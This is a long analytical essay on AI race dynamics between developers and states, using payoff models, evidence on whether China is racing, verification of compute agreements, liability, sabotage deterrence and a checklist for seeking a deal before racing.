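Sincere, well-informed governments have wrongly assumed that a rival was racing, as with the German bomb and the missile gap, and have wrongly taken a rival's word that it wasn't, as with the Soviet germ weapons. We can't infer from three famous cases which error is more common, particularly since people remember arms races and treaty violations better than quiet periods of accurate judgement.

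How a developer should allow for this depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose it is unsure whether its rival will match its choice or race regardless. The values come from the worked example, where each side values the other's safe win at 0.5.

| Risk from a hurried system | Cost of racing when the rival would have matched restraint | Cost of holding back when the rival races regardless | Holding back is better if the chance of a matching rival is above... |
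|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.172 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.112 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.360 | 0.052 | 13% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, wrongly trusting a rival does nearly three times as much harm as wrongly suspecting one. At 30%, wrongly suspecting a rival is the worse mistake. Someone who says it is always prudent to assume the worst about a rival is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the risk is low enough for misplaced trust to be the worse mistake.

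In all three historical cases, better evidence eventually settled the matter. The Americans needed about a year of satellite photographs to disprove the missile gap, but they took 17 years to uncover the Soviet programme, and did so only with the help of a defector. Some breaches of an agreement on AI will likewise be much easier to detect than others.

### Is China racing?

Americans who defend racing usually see China as the most important rival. Until recently, surprisingly few people had investigated whether China is racing to build superintelligence.

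Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts a Chinese strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

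Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't see the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Beijing neither talks nor behaves in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently itself. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

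If the story is wrong, technology companies may have helped spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes them promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile estimates are a good example.

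The companies could still be right despite their interest. They would have made the same argument if China had been racing as fast as it could. Their interest is a good reason to ignore their assurances and look at what Chinese officials and developers are doing.

The evidence was already mixed in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek described AGI as its goal, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC report from that October on Chinese talk of superintelligence. By 2026 the difference between China's government and its companies had become clearer.

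Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* found that Chinese developers were competing on different kinds of progress from American developers, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026) described officials who mainly wanted to spread AI through the whole economy in forms the state could monitor and steer. Neither account suggests that the Chinese government is staking everything on reaching superintelligence first.

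The companies look more like racers. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on self-improving AI, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to it. Five months later, the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) described the heads of Chinese laboratories discussing the idea openly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

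A Chinese company could set off the kind of intelligence explosion described earlier even if the Chinese government has no plan to dominate the world. This is a serious problem for anyone who still says that China isn't racing.

Officials also showed signs of concern that month. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with aims people never intended, and that such AI might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. Three days later, President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

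This evidence is limited. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds few details. The Soviet Union went further in 1972, when it signed a treaty. Still, a government that thinks AI could threaten human survival has at least one of the beliefs that would make restraint attractive. A year earlier, it was hard to show that any senior Chinese institution held that belief.

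The LessWrong post also suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they see less to gain from winning than American laboratories do, and less to fear. Such a company might refuse to slow down even if it had no wish to dominate anyone, because it thinks it is building a very useful product. Evidence about Beijing's ambitions therefore doesn't settle whether China would carry on if America slowed down.

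The public record suggests that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the leading American ones, and that their government mostly wants AI it can use and control. We don't know how either would respond to an American slowdown, because there hasn't been one.

### How the race looks from Beijing

Chinese officials also have to judge their rival, and they have plenty of reasons to conclude that America is racing. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An analyst in Beijing could cite the chip sales as evidence against this, but would probably struggle to persuade anyone.

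Rendall and colleagues worry that China may come to feel it has to race because so many Americans say it is already racing. This would be another case of Plous's perceptual dilemma, except that it could begin with only one side's mistake. If China did speed up, the Americans who had said it was racing would feel vindicated, and nobody could easily tell whether they had been right all along.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the United States could do about such fears. If foreign governments expect America to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they might develop their own AI more recklessly to keep up, or even go to war to prevent it. The proposed remedy is for America to show credibly that it would hold back. That is hard, but it may take less than it seems, because a rival that expects to catch up, or to gain some other advantage, only needs to believe that American restraint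 will last until then.

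## What makes an agreement to slow down hold?

An agreement to slow down can still collapse if one rival would gain by breaking it, even when both want to slow down and each knows that the other does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more willing to cooperate. One is trust, or how likely each company thinks the other is to hold back. The other four correspond to the payoffs R, S, T and P from the first section.

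When a hurried system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the worked example is a stag hunt, and a developer should hold back if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will. The table shows how far that 67% threshold falls when one of the payoffs changes by 0.05 in favor of holding back.

| Factor | Payoff it changes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Raises R, for holding back together | 51% |
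| Limited exposure | Raises S, for holding back alone | 53% |
| Limited advantage | Lowers T, for racing alone | 51% |
| Shared losses | Lowers P, for racing together | 53% |

All four changes help about equally in a stag hunt. At a 10% risk, however, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where more trust doesn't help. If the two sides play only once, small changes to S and P don't help either, because those payoffs matter only when the rival races. Only a higher R or a lower T can make mutual restraint stable.

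Other industries have changed these payoffs. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive, which lowers T and P. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, however much damage it does. Self-regulation can work, but it may need government enforcement. American nuclear plant operators police each other more successfully than chemical companies do, perhaps because a federal regulator can punish the operators if they fail.

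### Promises that depend on the rival

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only if named rivals also hold back. It mainly reduces the risk of holding back while a rival races. In the stag hunt above, a developer that promises to hold back whatever happens gets 0.413 if its rival races. If its promise is conditional, and it can see what the rival does in time to respond, it can race too and get 0.525. It then does at least as well as if it had raced from the start, and better if the rival holds back, so it doesn't need to trust the rival.

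*The Manhattan Trap* adds that in a stag hunt, one side's credible promise of this kind is enough to persuade the other to make one too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise lets the developer stop holding back once it discovers cheating, but its rival still has a reason to cheat.

The promise can still deter a cheat who expects to be caught. Suppose the risk is 10% and cheating, if discovered, is discovered early enough for the two developers to race on equal terms, so that a cheat who is caught gets 0.675. Cheating is then worse than keeping the deal if the chance of discovery is above 67%. (The threshold is 0.124, the gain from cheating undetected, divided by 0.184, the amount a cheat loses by being caught.) Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still support a deal, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

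Reputation is a weaker safeguard. A leader who breaks a public promise loses credibility, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival.

The threat to resume racing also has limits. Fudenberg and Koh show that it can keep two firms pacing forever only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they will reach. If either firm will eventually prefer a race, a permanent deal is impossible even if both like the deal now, though a temporary one might still work.

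In Fudenberg and Koh's version of the threat, both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed pace. This threat would be dangerous in practice because inspectors make mistakes and agreements are often vague about what counts as cheating. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, such a deal would have a 40% chance of ending by mistake within ten years. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep an error from setting off a spiral of distrust, though a rival may exploit a partner that forgives too easily.

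### How late can the news arrive?

A laboratory can finish a model months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh account for this delay by assuming that a firm deploys its new model after a fixed lag, and that its progress stays hidden and earns nothing until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

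The next table uses the same growth rates, speed of safety research and discount rate as the earlier examples from this model. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Any lag |

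If a racing firm took a year to gain one unit of capability, the three middle limits would be about one month, three months and seven months. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm would rather not race even if its rival never responded, so the lag doesn't matter.

Pacing is possible when firms learn quickly of each other's progress, but it isn't guaranteed, because racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them and report the firms' progress before deployment. They assume that an undeployed model doesn't affect how fast its developer can advance. If a laboratory can use such a model to speed up its own research, a hidden lead will grow faster, and the longest delay that still allows pacing will probably be shorter.

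### What can inspectors see?

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, which are hard to make and come from very few factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. It also warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job of monitoring AI chips into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking that known chips follow the rules. They think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, or halt production if that failed. Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but perhaps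 a million would still be missing.

The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends heavily on its size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that looks far too large for the building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
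| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. One test is limited evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide these data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could conceal 10,000 H100 chips, and they can't rule out a hidden site with 100,000, though it would be difficult.

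The damage a hidden site could do to an agreement depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass the limit in three days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take the same site about eight years to reach. But a higher limit allows more dangerous systems, and better algorithms will let developers do more with the same number of operations.

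Research is harder to police than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new algorithms in two leading 2024 models. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

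Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research, and many of them rely on people. At most tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies and test internal models for unexplained improvements. Every American nuclear power plant has had full-time inspectors since 1978. These methods will become less useful if AI takes over most of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might talk. Scher expects this to happen, and notes that AIs that do research are easy to copy and hard to find.

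### Inspection and secrecy

Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. For that, inspectors need to check the work itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording the traffic between machines in existing data centres. The operator declares what its machines did, and inspectors rerun the declared work to see if it matches the recorded traffic. Each side supplies computers it trusts, and they compare the results.

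Inspectors would only have to re-run a sample of computing jobs. If they re-ran a random 1%, and a cheat had to disguise 300 jobs, they would have a 95% chance of re-running at least one of the disguised jobs. Checking only a company's total use of computing power would be much easier, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals reveal too little to rule out secret development.

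Any check on compliance has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing anything a rival could use. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this tension is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state that lets inspectors count its weapons may also reveal their locations to a rival that could attack them. AI companies have a similar problem, because an inspector who sees a training run may learn how to copy it.

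Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones. That may be too optimistic, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and governments, and they can use the same chips to train a new model and to run an old one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips.

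Engineers are trying to design inspections that reveal less confidential information. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form, and inspectors learn only what both sides agreed to disclose. They still have to enter the building to check that the equipment is wired correctly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could analyse secret data without seeing it. According to the paper, verification is much less likely to succeed with small mobile systems such as AI-enabled weapons.

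These systems aren't ready to support a treaty yet. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would block hidden messages in a data centre's traffic. It estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is trivial compared with the cost of a data centre, so cost is not a good reason to avoid building the demonstration.

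### Liability and shared prizes

Even with perfect inspection, a government only learns who has cheated. It could make cheating less attractive by changing the payoffs. Tan considers making the first developer to deploy pay for a catastrophe. Only that developer would pay, so the payment wouldn't cancel out as the shared loss does. The table uses the earlier example, in which each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe.

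| Liability for an unsafe system | Lowest value of a safe system at which a competitor deploys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 500 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 122 |
| 2,000 | 233 |

A competitor liable for 2,000, twice one player's loss, is as cautious as the social planner who counted both players' losses. But nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Tan therefore wants developers to pay a deposit before they deploy, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong.

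That rule would need a much smaller deposit than Tan's calculation suggests. The figures in the table assume that the developer pays only if its system is unsafe, which has a 10% chance. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, losing 200 for certain has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing 2,000. But the rule depends on the certificate being reliable, and METR's reviews suggest that evaluators can't yet reliably tell whether a powerful model is safe. Tan also points out that a developer might willingly forfeit its deposit if the prize was dominance over everyone else.

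The other remedy is to share the prize. In Tan's model, small shares achieve little. Giving the second player 20% of the value raises the lowest value at which a competitor deploys from 11 to 19, and raising it to the planner's minimum of 233 would take a share of nearly 48%. Sharing works better combined with liability. A 30% share alone raises the competitor's minimum to 28 and a liability of 500 alone raises it to 67, but together they raise it to 167.

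Sharing looks more promising in the worked example, where the gap between winning and losing is smaller to begin with. Suppose the winner of a race that ends without catastrophe gives 0.2 of its value to the loser, making winning worth 0.8 and losing 0.7. At a 10% risk, racing while the other side holds back is then worth 0.717, less than the 0.735 from holding back together, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

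Both remedies need someone to enforce them. American courts could hold two American laboratories to a contract, but no court could make a country with a decisive strategic advantage share its winnings. Liability that applied to only one side could backfire, because the other side would deploy as early as before.

### Threatening sabotage

States that can't agree might try to deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on its data centres. This threat lowers T, the payoff for racing alone, without needing the racing country's consent.

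The threat of sabotage has to be credible, which depends on how likely sabotage is to start a war. Suppose sabotage would always work and restore mutual restraint, but might start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. In the worked example, a country whose rival has begun to race gets 0.675 by racing too, so sabotage is better only if the chance of war is below about 8%. If hurried systems carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth less and the limit rises to 29%. The threat is therefore most believable when both sides already think racing is very dangerous.

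*The Manhattan Trap* warns that an attacker may believe it can keep a conflict small. Cyberattacks and conventional weapons seem less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full retaliation, which could make leaders more willing to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include carefully designed deterrence among the alternatives to racing, but they also count preventive war among racing's main dangers. They think the risk of such a war is greatest when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

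A saboteur also has to find the data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that a determined government could hide a substantial one. Even an attacker that knows where a data centre is may not know what it is being used for, so it could destroy a site that was only serving customers or spare one that was training a superintelligence. Destroying the machines wouldn't destroy a finished model if its owner had kept a copy elsewhere.

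An agreement with inspections would help settle what is forbidden and show who is doing it. Sabotage might then be a last resort against a country that broke the agreement. It is a poor substitute for an agreement, because a country that expects an attack has good reason to bury its data centres, scatter them and keep inspectors out, which would make a later agreement much harder to verify.

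## What should be checked before concluding that no deal exists?

A developer that decides no deal is possible because so much can go wrong with an agreement, and goes back to racing, is relying on a prediction about what its rivals would accept. That prediction may be wrong. The developer also has a duty to look for a less dangerous option before it endangers everyone, though it is harder to say how thoroughly it has to look.

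### What is a search worth?

In the worked example, where hurried systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, slowing down in the hope that a rival will follow is the better choice only if the developer is at least about 74% sure that the rival will.

An offer to slow down only if the rival does too requires much less confidence. The developer gets 0.735 if the rival accepts and both hold back, and still gets 0.675 if the rival refuses and both race. If the rival accepts with probability k, the offer adds 0.06k to the developer's expected value. Even a 10% chance of acceptance adds 0.006, so looking for a deal is worthwhile if the search lowers that value by less than 0.006.

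A 10% chance of a deal is worth 0.006 to the developer. When both sides race, each percentage point of its chance of winning is worth 0.0045, so it could let that chance fall from 50% to 48.7% and still break even. Having a small team work on an offer would probably reduce a large laboratory's chance by less than that. If hurried systems carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, a deal is worth 0.21 instead of 0.06, and the developer could give up six percentage points for a 10% chance of getting one.

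These figures assume that the developer keeps racing until a deal takes effect and that a refusal leaves the race as it was. They also assume that both sides keep the deal. This assumption is less safe, because at a 10% risk the rival would be tempted to cheat. If u is the chance that the rival, having accepted, cheats without anyone noticing in time, the offer is worth k(0.06 − 0.232u). With both k and u at 10%, the offer is worth about 0.0037. If u is above 26%, the developer would be better off without the deal.

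### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that when a rational person is deciding alone, collecting free evidence first can't lower the expected value of the decision, and will raise it if the evidence might change what the person does. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

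Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to match its restraint or to race regardless.

| | Rival would match | Rival races regardless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without finding out | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Hold back without finding out | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.619 |
| Find out, then choose | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.705 |

If the developer finds out whether the rival would match before it chooses, it can take the better result in each column, so its average can't be worse than if it had chosen without knowing. Here it gains 0.03, which is 0.06 multiplied by the 50% chance that the rival would match.

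*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains that the theorem applies only if getting the evidence takes no money or time and uses up no other opportunities, and if looking doesn't affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. It also describes cases where free evidence harms even someone deciding alone. In one, you glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and you can't tell a direction from its neighbours. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You then think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, and lose if you bet on it. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. *Can free evidence be bad?* adds that the theorem doesn't extend to people whose probabilities are vague, as a developer's estimate of k surely would be.

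Ahmed and Salow instead recommend making your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. A conditional offer does this by making the developer's pace depend on what its rival does, so the developer doesn't have to know beforehand whether the rival would slow down.

Good's theorem can also fail when rivals can react to what someone learns. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down in games where an action changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two manufacturers choosing how much to produce. Suppose that the price is 12 minus their total output and that production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and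 the other can see its choice, the first makes 6 units, and the second's best response is to make 3 and earn 9. The extra information leaves the second manufacturer worse off because the first knows its choice will be seen and produces more as a result.

An AI developer's enquiries could also change what its rival does, and in some of the models described earlier, better information made a race worse. Good's theorem therefore supports private research, such as studying a rival's spending, more strongly than it supports an offer the rival will see. The case for an offer depends on the calculation above, including its assumption that a refusal does no harm.

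### Six questions

Researchers have argued for many of the items below, but the list itself, its order and its standards of evidence are inferences from their work. The list starts with what a developer can study privately and ends with the outside reviewer, who needs to see all the other answers.

| Question | Good reason to give up on a deal | Not good enough | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rival racing, and would it stop if we did? | It kept going after a slowdown that it could verify | It is moving fast now | Published argument |
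| Has anyone made a specific, verifiable offer? | It rejected written terms and proposed no others | Nobody has asked it | Published conditions for a deal; the need to make an offer is an inference |
| Have the parties tried partial deals? | It also refused shorter and narrower ones | It refused a complete halt | Published proposals; the need to try them first is an inference |
| Could a government or third party enforce a deal? | Those with the power refused, or could not impose a large enough penalty | No law requires it yet | Published argument |
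| How much of a lead could we spend on safety? | The rival is so close that any delay would probably lose the race | We would prefer to keep our lead | Published argument |
| Has someone without a stake reviewed the conclusion? | An independent reviewer saw the evidence and agreed | Our own staff agreed | Inference from calls for outside review of safety |

### Would the rival stop?

A rival may be moving fast because the developer is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing can convince an opponent that mutual restraint isn't feasible, even when it is. The developer therefore needs evidence about what the rival would do if circumstances changed.

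Sometimes a rival has already given some evidence that it would accept a deal. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. These conference remarks don't show that either company would sign anything, but a competitor who heard them would have little reason to assume that both would keep racing whatever happened.

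Rivals' behaviour is better evidence of whether a deal is possible. A developer could announce a short delay for safety work, let outsiders confirm it, and watch how its rivals respond. It shouldn't treat a partial response as a refusal, because in Gan's model of competing laboratories, when one slows down alone, the others slow down only part of the way. A rival might slow down further under an agreement that bound everyone.

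### Has anyone made a specific offer?

"We would stop if they did" is too vague for a rival to accept. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A serious offer would set out specific terms for meeting these requirements.

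A proposal for a pause should also explain how the pause could end, since few rivals would agree to one with no way out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies build on the safety conditions they already require before releasing a model. They would need to turn these necessary conditions for release into sufficient conditions for relaxing an agreement.

A developer can start from existing proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote the draft treaty described in the previous section, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave current AI applications available. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

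Whether such a plan could hold depends on its details. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from an open race, minus what it pays for monitoring. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

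Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret project would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The countries need more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to begin it if monitoring cost twice as much. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show why a developer can't decide whether a deal exists without considering how long it would last and what monitoring would cost.

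### Would a smaller deal work?

In Gan's main example, two countries that couldn't sustain a three-year pause could sustain an eighteen-month one, so a rival's refusal of a long pause is weak evidence that it would refuse a short one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei has proposed waiting just 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

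A deal could also cover only the most dangerous work. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to shift resources to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. It could still earn money from AI, which should make the rule easier to accept than a complete halt.

The deal could also cover fewer parties, such as two American laboratories, though they would have to consider how the others would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list kinds of cooperation that don't directly limit anyone's capabilities, including joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. A company has less reason to cheat on this kind of deal because it can use a better safety technique without falling behind.

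The worked example gives a rough estimate of what a smaller deal is worth. Suppose both sides keep racing but agree to drop one dangerous practice, which reduces the risk from each hurried system from 10% to 8% without changing who wins. Each side's expected value rises by 0.015, a quarter of what it would gain from mutual restraint. The smaller deal is therefore the better one to propose if the rival is more than four times as likely to accept it. The developer could propose both, but it should watch for a rival that accepts the smaller deal to avoid discussing the larger one.

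### Could someone enforce it?

The American government could enforce a deal between American companies, but had not done so by December 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. These omissions aren't evidence that the government would refuse to enforce a slowdown if the companies agreed on one first and then brought it to the government.

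For states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to stop a major power, and they offer severe economic sanctions as a starting point. In Gan's model of a pause, the penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development. This threat is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes and only 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

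Governments can prepare for enforcement before they agree to slow down. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines for rapid progress and get verification measures ready. If the two countries later wanted a deal, they could check compliance sooner.

### How much of a lead could the developer spend?

Even a developer that finds no deal may be able to slow down by itself for a while. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

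In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone spends 12 months on safety research instead of advancing, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a 12-month pause by both countries, but the leader uses up its entire lead. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

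The leader can also use its lead badly. When Gan's leader follows a rule that limits its risk each month, it slows down most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up while both are at that stage, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety should work out what its rival will do in the meantime.

### Does anyone without a stake agree?

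A developer that wants to race has a motive to conclude that no deal is possible, and its staff may share it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors would examine the models, but a company could also ask an independent reviewer to examine its offers, the replies it received and its reasons for giving up on a deal.

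The reviewer shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for future work, and should be free to publish a disagreement. Someone campaigning to end AI development also has a stake, so a company might do best to appoint two reviewers with different sympathies.

It would also help if laboratories published some of their reasoning. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that they record their decisions and name who has the power to make them. If a laboratory's published record also included its reasons for believing that its competitors would never stop, those competitors could correct any mistakes.

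### Objections to searching

One objection is that there isn't time. CFR lists time first among the obstacles to an AI pause, and building a verification system could easily take longer than training the next model. The objection is strongest when rivals are close. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

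A developer can keep racing while it looks for a deal, and even a few weeks are enough to ask its competitors directly whether they would accept one. Verification takes time to set up, which is a reason to start early. If a developer waits until the danger is obvious, an inspection system may not be ready.

Another objection is that an offer reveals weakness. A rival might conclude that the developer is falling behind or has frightened itself, and speed up. If making an offer reduced the developer's chance of winning by two percentage points, the offer would be worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance were above 15%. The risk is probably smaller for the leader, who has the most to give up.

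A developer can also look for a deal without revealing much. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that a laboratory start by publishing how it makes decisions, because this discloses nothing about its capabilities and doesn't commit it to slowing down. Rivals could also privately tell a trusted third party whether they would stop if the others did. The third party could announce the answers only if everyone said yes, so that any refusal would remain secret.

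Rivals might also use talks to stall. That works only against a developer that slows down during the talks, so a developer should keep its pace until verification begins and put an expiry date on its offer. Stalling is more dangerous once a pause is in force. A year into Gan's pause, a secret project could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who took ten months to report it would be too late. An agreement therefore needs deadlines for answering inspectors' questions, and these should get shorter as the pause goes on.

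### When may the search stop?

A duty to search for a deal can end even though there is always another offer to make. Good's theorem doesn't require looking forever. Ahmed and Salow note that Good wouldn't tell you to pay every accountant to check your tax return. Each failed attempt also makes it less likely that a deal exists, so eventually the next attempt isn't worth making.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a workable deal exists, and that if it does, each serious attempt has a 50% chance of finding it.

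| Failed attempts so far | Chance that a deal exists | Value of the next attempt at 10% risk | Value of the next attempt at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0030 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.0016 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

If each attempt at a deal lowers the developer's expected value by 0.001, the developer should stop after two failures when the risk is 10% and after four when it is 30%. Repeating an offer the rival has rejected counts as a new attempt only if something has changed.

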